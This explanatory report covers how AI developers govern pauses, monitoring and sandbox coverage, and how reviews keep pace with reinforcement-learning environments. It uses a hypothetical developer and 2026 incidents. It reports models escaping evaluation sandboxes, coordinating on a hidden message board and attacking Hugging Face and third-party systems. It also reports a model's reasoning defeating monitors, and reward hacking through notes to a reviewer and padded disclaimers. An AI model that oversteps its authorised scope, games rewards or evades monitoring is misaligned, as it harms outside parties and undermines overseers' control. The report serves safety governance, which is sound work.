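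probability that the alert is real × cost of the harm > cost of the pause

Suppose a day's pause costs Brackley $300,000, and a real breach would cause $60 million of harm, mostly to other people. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real breach is above 0.5%. But a manager who counts only the $3 million of harm that would fall on Brackley itself wouldn't stop unless the chance was above 10%. This can happen even if the manager isn't reckless, because anyone responsible for the launch date feels the full cost of a pause but only part of the harm to strangers.

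Brackley therefore lets the on-call engineer stop any run without permission, and promises not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith. Before a run can restart, the head of research must explain what happened and what has changed, and the safety officer must agree. The rules for restarting are stricter because a needless pause loses a day, while a mistaken restart could cause a breach. An abrupt stop can also do damage, so each entry in the authorisation register must also explain how to stop that run safely.

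### Who advises, decides and overrides at three developers

A title such as "safety council" does not show whether a body advises, decides, can override other people's decisions or is only informed of them. Work can go ahead despite an adviser's warning, but not if the decider refuses. A body that is only informed can act only through whatever other powers it has. The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assign these roles differently.

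| Developer and policy | Advises | Decides | Can override | Is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (May 2025) | Internal and external reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general authority over management | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Board | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
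| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance bodies, with three councils as examples | Not specified | Government authorities, in some severe cases |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had broader duties than any other safety post in these documents. The officer approved training and deployment decisions, oversaw how staff applied the policy, received reports of non-compliance, and had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, the officer and the chief executive both had to approve a model's release, so either could block it.

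However, the post is not clearly part of the second line. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A senior founder can probably stop work in practice more easily than a mid-level risk manager could, and Kaplan understands what he is approving. But he also belongs to the scientific leadership whose models the policy restrains, and the European code tries to avoid that combination of roles.

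Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust had to be told of a decision to deploy a high-capability model before the deployment, and the board had to consult it on changes to the policy. Neither provision lets the trust veto a model. It can choose directors who might object, but replacing directors is too slow to stop a particular training run. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in February 2026, so these provisions may have changed.

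At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, advises the leadership, which may reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees the leadership's decisions and can demand reports. The framework lets the board reverse the leadership's decisions. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a business controlled by a non-profit foundation. The agreements confirmed that the committee could require further safety measures, up to halting a release.

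This gives people outside the management team real power to override decisions. But halting a release doesn't stop a training run or an internal evaluation, which is where OpenAI's models caused trouble in 2026. The board's power to reverse decisions may reach further, if it hears about them in time. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations about moving models from one stage to the next "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations have to go to either body.

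Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the hardest of the three to apply. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response plan. The framework lists three examples, joined by "and/or": the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google may well have internal rules for which one decides, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework who would make the final decision if two of the councils disagreed.

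### What twelve published frameworks contain

These three developers describe their governance in more detail than most. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers gave each developer a score on every criterion, with a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement.

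The twelve frameworks had a median overall score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. On having a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal audit. The researchers also found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

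Governance has the largest gap between ordinary and best practice. A company that copied the strongest published commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still under development. If so, developers have less excuse for lacking a risk officer than for lacking a risk estimate, because appointing an officer does not require a scientific advance.

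The study scores documents and does not measure practice. A company could have an excellent audit team and score 0% because its framework omits it, or score well by describing an officer whom everybody ignores. OpenAI, for example, employs a head of safety but gets no credit for an executive risk officer. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. They involve judgement and use a benchmark that SaferAI helped to develop, so a developer that disagrees with SaferAI about good risk management would not have to accept its score.

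Even so, omissions from a framework matter, because an employee who wants to challenge a decision needs to know who made it and who can reverse it. In California, a large developer must follow its published framework, so an office named there is also harder to abolish quietly.

### Should safety staff work inside research?

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reorganised its safety work once or twice in the summer of 2026. Drawing on a report in Wired, Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, a new title for her. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety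 organisation under a research lead.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

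OpenAI rejected this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff lead the work by subject, but they disagree about whether the team still exists. For judging the process, the team's name matters less than whether anyone has the duty and the time to combine the work across subjects.

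Developers have good reasons to place safety staff inside research. Much of a model's behaviour comes from how the developer trains it, so a separate team that reviews the finished model is too late to change the rewards that shaped it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques, which aim to make models behave as intended, across more stages of training, and improving its reward systems to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Safety staff would struggle to do either from outside the research organisation. Subject leaders may also understand a cyberattack or a pathogen better than a general risk team does.

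Critics object first that people can lose sight of the overall risk. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all of it, though OpenAI could answer that Jain does. An attack by a model may depend on its hacking skill, its tendency to overstep instructions and a gap in monitoring, and three specialists could each judge their own part tolerable.

They also object that if the same executive answers for research progress and for safety, a disagreement between the two may end in her office without anyone outside hearing about it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a broader version of this complaint. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has yet tested this allegation, and even if proven, it would not show that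 the reorganisation caused the problem.

The best-known argument for independent safety oversight comes from spaceflight. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and any waivers from them. The programme also funded much of the safety work that should have been a check on its decisions.

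The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, because a manager under a deadline tends to interpret doubtful evidence as permission to continue. The Board saw this in the shuttle programme, which had come to accept foam strikes as routine because earlier shuttles had returned safely after them.

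Under the proposal, the shuttle programme's engineers would still have designed the shuttle and worked on its hazards, but they could no longer have granted themselves waivers from requirements. An AI developer could likewise keep safety researchers inside the research organisation and let only someone with no stake in the launch date grant waivers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so it cannot grant or refuse them. Glaese's combined post also could not fill the monitoring role in the European code, but OpenAI could give that role to another executive.

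NASA's independent authority had detailed engineering requirements to enforce, but frontier AI has few agreed standards for what counts as safe enough. An authority at an AI developer would have to write many of them itself, probably with help from the researchers it was meant to judge. It would also need direct access to test results and monitoring data. Otherwise, like a bank's second line, it would see only what others chose to show it. These difficulties matter more for how to set up the authority than for whether the people with the deadline should grant their own exceptions.

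### Stopping work at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's staff can stop work after a top-priority alert, which signals a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

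The rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure, so those who want to continue have to prove that there is no problem. Without it, somebody would have to prove that a problem was real before interrupting expensive work. The rule fits the arithmetic in Brackley's case, where even a small chance of a serious breach justified losing a day.

In its description, OpenAI names three teams but does not explain who may restart the activity or what happens if the research team thinks an alert is false and the security team disagrees. The rule applies only to the highest-priority alerts, so how much it covers depends on how the system ranks alerts. In August, the monitoring behind the rule was compulsory for RL training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier flagship, and for all use of Astra with tools.

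People also need a stop mechanism that works. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet in September, monitoring soon flagged it, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built its 35-second stop control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it no longer relies on each research project to provide its own shutdown mechanism.

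Unlike the shorter pauses, the longer ones stopped whole categories of work. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then examined each piece of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in RL training also followed this incident.

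In a separate step, OpenAI restricted Astra from 7 August because of its possible Critical rating. OpenAI's framework required these restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

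An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because of the pause and the extra safety work. Forkast quotes Glaese as saying in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal." OpenAI therefore accepted delays to a flagship product, but it did so after a public incident, when continuing as before would also have hurt the company. This makes the pauses weaker evidence of how it would treat a warning that nobody outside knew about.

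Anthropic took a different position at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. The same article noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. Good safeguards reduce how often someone has to stop the work, but a developer still needs someone who can stop it when those safeguards fail.

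OpenAI began its 11-day pause in September. Late that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI based the decision on test results and made it before the public had access, which is how a review point should work.

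It is much less clear who made these decisions. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September describe what "we" paused and restarted without naming a person or body. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend a response to Astra's Critical rating and the chief executive or a delegate would decide, so the restrictions of 7 August were probably decided that way. It is harder to tell who decided on the two-week RL pause, because OpenAI described its response as going beyond the framework. Glaese and chief executive Sam Altman both publicly supported the August pause, but their statements do not show that either ordered it. The Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the leadership could equally have done so before the committee had to act.

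Knowing who ordered OpenAI's pauses would help predict what happens in the next case. If the chief executive ordered every pause, the process depends on the judgement of one person who is also responsible for revenue. If the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee insisted on a pause against the leadership's wishes, OpenAI has a working check that its published framework only partly describes. A developer could settle the question by publishing a short record of each major stop, naming the offices that proposed it, decided on it and approved the restart, along with anyone who objected.

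## Placing safety checks at every stage where models run

Brackley's on-call engineer can now stop any run, but she will do so only if an alert reaches her, which depends on where Brackley has placed its checks. Published frameworks focus most on the period just before public release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for High-capability models before deployment, but requires them during development only for Critical-capability models.

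Developers have good reason to concentrate safety checks on release. Outsiders, some with bad intentions, then gain access to the model, and the number of users may jump from hundreds to millions. Releases are also rare enough for senior staff to examine each one carefully, which they could not do for thousands of experiments.

But a release check mainly controls what customers can do with a finished model. During training, evaluation and internal use, the model can cause harm through its own actions, sometimes with more access than any customer would get. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. A release check also misses models that are never considered for release. For example, a research team may train a model only to try out a method.

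### A table of workloads and safeguards

A workload is a kind of job in which a model runs, such as a training run or a set of tests. A developer can find workloads that lack protection by drawing a table with a row for each workload and a column for each safeguard, then writing in each cell who provides that safeguard for that workload. Brackley's first version of this table has two empty cells.

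| Workload | Isolation | Access limits | Monitoring | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL training | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | Security team | On-call engineer |
| Evaluations by Brackley's staff | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | *Empty* | On-call engineer |
| Evaluations by an outside partner | *Empty* | Infrastructure team, through the partner's access key | Security team, from the model's requests | On-call engineer, by cancelling the key |
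| Coding agents that staff use | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | Security team | On-call engineer |
| Customer access | Product team | Product team | Security team | On-call engineer |

The first gap arose because the evaluation team built its own computing setup, which sends no data to the monitoring program. The evaluation team thought the security team monitored everything, but the security team knew it didn't and saw no need to monitor a sealed sandbox. The gap also weakens the safeguard in the next cell of the row, because the on-call engineer can stop an evaluation but won't receive an alert when one needs stopping.

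The second gap is in the model testing that Brackley's partner does on its own machines. Brackley assumes that the partner has cut those machines off from the internet, the partner assumes that Brackley's setup files do this, and nobody checks.

Brackley should take the rows from records, because people tend to forget the same workloads they forgot to protect. It uses the launch system's log, its cloud computing bills, and every contract that gives an outsider access to a model. The bills are essential because the evaluation team's machines never appeared in the log.

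A tick in a cell can also hide a partial gap. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July 2026, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier RL runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agent use. Both rows would have been ticked. The percentage of activity monitored, calculated from the logs, would be more informative.

Even a high percentage can mislead if the risk is concentrated in the remainder. The share of unauthorised attempts that monitoring catches is the sum, over all workloads, of

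share of attempts in that workload × share of its runs monitored × detection rate

Suppose 6,000 of the 200,000 jobs that Brackley runs each week are its own evaluations, and it monitors all the others, which gives it 97% coverage. If monitoring detects 95% of the attempts in the jobs it covers, but half of all attempts occur in the evaluations, Brackley catches only 47.5% of all attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives reasons to expect attempts to be concentrated in evaluations. Cyber evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

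### Listing safeguards by function, stage or threat

Developers often list their safeguards in simpler ways, such as by function, which means grouping them by kind of protection or by the department that provides them. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it described its approach as monitoring, alignment and security measures. Such a list makes it easy to assign owners and budgets, but an entry for "monitoring" doesn't show whether the company monitors every workload or only two.

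A list organised by stage follows a model from training to release. It suits review points because a manager can see what must be in place before the model moves on. It works less well for a workload that belongs to several stages. For example, developers evaluate models during training, before release and after it, so each stage's manager may think another is responsible for the evaluations.

Frontier safety frameworks mostly list safeguards by threat, such as a customer who wants help with a weapon or a model that acts without authorisation. This is the best way to check that each kind of harm has a safeguard, but it doesn't show where the safeguard operates. Brackley could list isolation and monitoring as its safeguards against unauthorised action even if they covered only three of its five workloads.

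Brackley uses all three. The columns of its coverage table come from its list of threats, the names in the cells come from its list of functions, and the review dates come from its list of stages. The drawback is that the table is hard to keep up to date. A larger developer with 40 workloads and eight safeguards would have 320 cells, and some would be out of date within a week. Brackley's launch system therefore blocks any workload that has no row, and the security team checks the cloud bills against the table every month to find machines outside that system.

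### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but containment failed, and they shared what they found on an improvised message board. OpenAI attributes most of the attack that followed to a research model it never intended to release.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

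| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet despite the restrictions | An internal team sees some of this and some message board activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in a shared internal service | OpenAI's security team, which fixes and later rebuilds the service |
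| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contains the attack and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI, which investigates an alert and traces the Hugging Face attack to its own models |

OpenAI told the public about its role on 21 July.

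OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training, which it considered the highest-risk workloads because they involved capable models that could use tools and reach sensitive systems or networks. A test in a sealed sandbox probably looked safer because it was not supposed to reach any network.

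OpenAI has not said who was responsible for monitoring the evaluations. Staff had tested and validated the sandbox, so they may have expected it to make monitoring unnecessary. If so, they were in the same position as Brackley's security team.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. When it later ran the evaluation with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. In a later replay, OpenAI's newer monitoring also raised an alert long before the breach. A developer can justify weakening a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but this doesn't justify leaving the test unmonitored.

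People noticed warning signs twice before the attack. One team saw disallowed internet access about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The security team fixed the faults it had found, and the evaluations resumed. Under Brackley's restart rule, the head of research would have had to explain why the agents had caused an outage before the evaluations could resume, which might have led someone to ask the team that had seen the earlier activity.

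OpenAI's release rules could not have prevented the attack, because they required safeguards only for models that were candidates for release or rated Critical, and the main model was neither. There may have been other such cases. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, in the lawsuit against OpenAI, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Anthropic's models in outside evaluations

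OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic later described the damage in more detail. One model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real.

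Nobody appears to have noticed the three incidents while the evaluations were running. Anthropic found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access, so Anthropic seems to have lacked a complete list of such evaluations. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

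Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April that included making its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic wrote that this work had missed evaluations, above all third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally had automated systems review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they took place on a third party's systems. That may be true of its own computers, but the models were also Anthropic's. The April effort seems to have covered only the machines Anthropic controlled, although its models also ran elsewhere. In effect, the company left isolation to the partner. It acknowledges that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and lacked a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed.

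Anthropic's pre-release audits of model behaviour also gave no warning of misconduct this severe. According to Anthropic, the audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one. In a simulation of the software package incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

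Better audits would help, but they can come too late. All four incidents happened during evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so the models were already acting on real systems while the company was still gathering evidence about how they behave.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident that isolation would not have prevented. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. This kind of evaluation needs its own row in the coverage table because it deliberately runs without isolation and so relies more on the other safeguards.

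### New rules for partners and new review points

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under a set of required practices, which it says it also follows internally. They apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. The partner should:

- run the tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation begins;
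- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each exercise has a solution;
- tell the model in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the exercise if it leaves the permitted scope.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that it matters to check whether tasks have a solution. Agents that cannot succeed within the rules have more reason to look for ways around them. OpenAI's July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

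The practices also require boundaries to be written as instructions, such as "do not access the internet". A statement such as "you do not have internet access" may be false. It was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic thinks the statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

These practices fill most of the empty cells, but the published version does not name anyone at Anthropic who confirms that a partner has followed them. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners whose use of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards goes beyond evaluation.

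OpenAI first extended its monitoring, closing a gap that existed in July. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all frontier RL runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In November 2026, OpenAI then published a scheme that organises its wider safety process around three stages of a model's life, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

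| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes and several layers of isolation, with no live internet in frontier training environments |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests, system-level protections and close monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions or send out data |
| External deployment | Protection against misuse and misalignment among large numbers of users |

Isolating a model becomes less useful as staff give it more access. A model that helps engineers needs access to their code, so the company depends more on how the model behaves and how quickly someone can intervene.

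The reviews between stages would probably not have stopped the July attack, because the main model was still in research and nobody had proposed moving it to the next stage. During research, OpenAI has to rely on containment, monitoring and whatever approval it requires for individual runs.

Senior review is optional under the scheme ("may be reviewed"), so staff can also advance a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had made a firmer promise in July about referral after the Hugging Face incident, saying it would take its completed review to both the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

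Some flexibility makes sense, because a minor update does not need the board's attention. Brackley requires a model to be referred to the chief safety officer and the board only if it scores higher than every earlier model on a cyber test, if any safeguard on its next workload has failed a test, or if a reviewer objects.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI hopes to use safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development, including training and the application of safeguards, as well as deployment. A developer would then have to explain why a model is safe enough to train before making the case for deploying it.

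The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on such documentation cover only RL training and leave out internal and external deployment. A developer has to provide evidence on three subjects:

- Alignment: the training does not reward cheating, and the developer has measured whether the model behaves as intended and whether it recognises tests.
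- Containment: the developer has attacked the sandbox, and every service the model could touch, using recent versions of its frontier models.
- Monitoring: live monitoring can detect misconduct, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

Several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto would give the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

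A safety case also has to connect its pieces of evidence. Brackley might argue that few models will try to overstep, that isolation will hold back most of those that do, and that monitoring will catch the rest. If the safeguards fail independently, then

unstopped escapes per week = jobs × chance of an attempt × chance that isolation fails × chance that monitoring misses it

Even a perfect result on Brackley's conduct test allows for about 200 escape attempts a week. If isolation fails to stop 1% of them and monitoring misses 5% of those escapes, 0.1 escapes a week, or about five a year, go unstopped. Brackley's goal is to have none, so good results on all three tests are not yet enough to show that it meets that goal.

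The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. The same mistaken or biased reasoning that led to the harmful actions would also have defeated the check on them. If half of Brackley's escapes evaded its monitoring in this way, the total would rise from about five a year to one a week. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests in which the model tries to get past all the safeguards at once.

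Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI safety cases for departing from established practice in safety assurance, and argue that the foundations of these cases need rethinking. One difference is that engineers in older industries usually argue that a particular design is safe in a particular setting, and a change to either is a reason to revisit the argument. A model in training changes continually, and the developer starts the run partly to find out what the model will be able to do. OpenAI concedes some of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying that new complexity at each level of capability makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

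Another difficulty is completeness. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would be far better than current practice if the company carried them out in full. But he doubts that they would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on listing risks. A developer can address every risk on its list and still miss the one that causes harm because nobody thought to include it.

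These objections are a stronger argument against treating a completed safety case as proof that a run is safe than against requiring one. A safety case for OpenAI's July evaluation would have had to explain what would happen if the sandbox failed, and whoever wrote that part would have needed to find out whether the monitors ran on evaluations.

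## Giving safety work enough people, time and computing power

Gathering evidence for a safety case takes skilled people, time and hardware that other teams also want. Even a well-designed check that has an owner and happens at the right stage will fail if work arrives faster than the owner can handle it.

### How a backlog forms

Brackley trains its models in RL environments, and a faulty one can teach a model to reward hack (cheat for a high score). Brackley's researchers write 1,000 new environments a week with help from existing models. An automated reviewer flags 10% of them as possibly faulty, and a person spends two hours on each of these to decide whether it needs fixing. Brackley has four human reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for this work.

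The 100 flagged environments need 200 hours of review, but the reviewers have only 120. They finish 60 and leave 40, so after ten weeks 400 are waiting. In general,

weekly growth of the backlog = new environments × share flagged − reviewer-hours ÷ hours per review

| Situation | Flagged per week | Hours needed | Reviewed per week | Left unreviewed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 200 | 60 | 40 |
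| Output doubles | 200 | 400 | 60 | 140 |
| Three more reviewers | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 fewer false alarms | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| No entry before review | 100 | 200 | 60 | 40, kept out of training |

Doubling output makes the backlog grow more than three times as fast, because the reviewers already had no time to spare and every additional flag goes unreviewed. The manager who decides to double output may never see this, because another team manages the queue.

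Adding three reviewers would stop the backlog from growing but leave only ten spare hours a week. That is enough to review five waiting cases, so clearing the existing 400 would take 80 weeks. If output then doubled, the larger team would fall behind by 95 cases a week.

Reducing false alarms may take fewer resources. If half of the 100 flags are false alarms, an automated reviewer that raises 40 fewer false alarms cuts the work to 120 hours. But Brackley could also get fewer flags by making the reviewer less sensitive, and the weekly figures would look the same. Brackley therefore has to plant environments with known faults and confirm that the new version still finds the faults.

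Keeping environments out of training until they are reviewed doesn't shorten the queue, but it makes the backlog a problem for the training team. If Brackley let the 40 leftover environments into training while they waited, and half had real faults, the model would train on 20 more faulty environments every week. Keeping them out leaves the training team with fewer environments than it wanted, which gives it a reason to pay for more reviewers or write fewer broken environments, but also a reason to hurry the reviewers. At 72 minutes per review, the original four could get through all 100 flags, and the backlog would disappear from Brackley's reports even if the reviews had become worthless.

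### Anthropic's environment review in 2026

Anthropic had the same problem in the spring of 2026. Anthropic says it had been building tools to catch bad behaviour in reinforcement learning (RL) since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it noticed only late in training. These tools grew from a few automated classifiers into a review of every environment before and during training.

In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit carried over from environments that did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a saved version from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.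 A rollback like this loses fairly little training, but only if someone notices the problem within days.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each flagged environment, and staff could not filter or fix faults as quickly as they appeared. Anthropic has not published the number of environments, reviewers or hours involved, so outsiders cannot calculate how far behind it was.

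In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the review had caught numerous faults before training but missed some, and that the company had not measured how well the review worked. It did have figures for a separate system that monitors the model's behaviour during training. In a test, that system detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to treat them as severe. The hacks it did not reliably detect included cases in which a model completes only the part of a task that earns marks.

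Anthropic found another fault in the software that its environments shared. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes (individual attempts at a task), a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning, because a model might learn to write reasoning that scores well and hide how it reached its decision. The error was limited to office tasks, tasks done through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

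Anthropic was unsure how much a training fault had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without showing it. If so, the fault had weakened a different safeguard, the monitors that depend on reading a model's reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the shared software and the review process, and required environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each needed a fix and a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

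These environments were already in use, so the earlier process had either missed their faults or failed to act on them. A freeze alone would not have corrected that process. At Brackley, a four-week freeze would let the reviewers clear 240 of the 400 waiting environments, but the backlog would grow by 40 a week again once the freeze ended. Anthropic's specification and certification rule could have a longer-lasting effect, because the specification should prevent some faults and the rule requires repaired environments to wait for approval.

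The new process still depended on people's judgement. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It did not explain why the reviewers did this, but a reviewer who has seen many false alarms may come to expect them, and dismissing a flag is usually quicker than investigating it.

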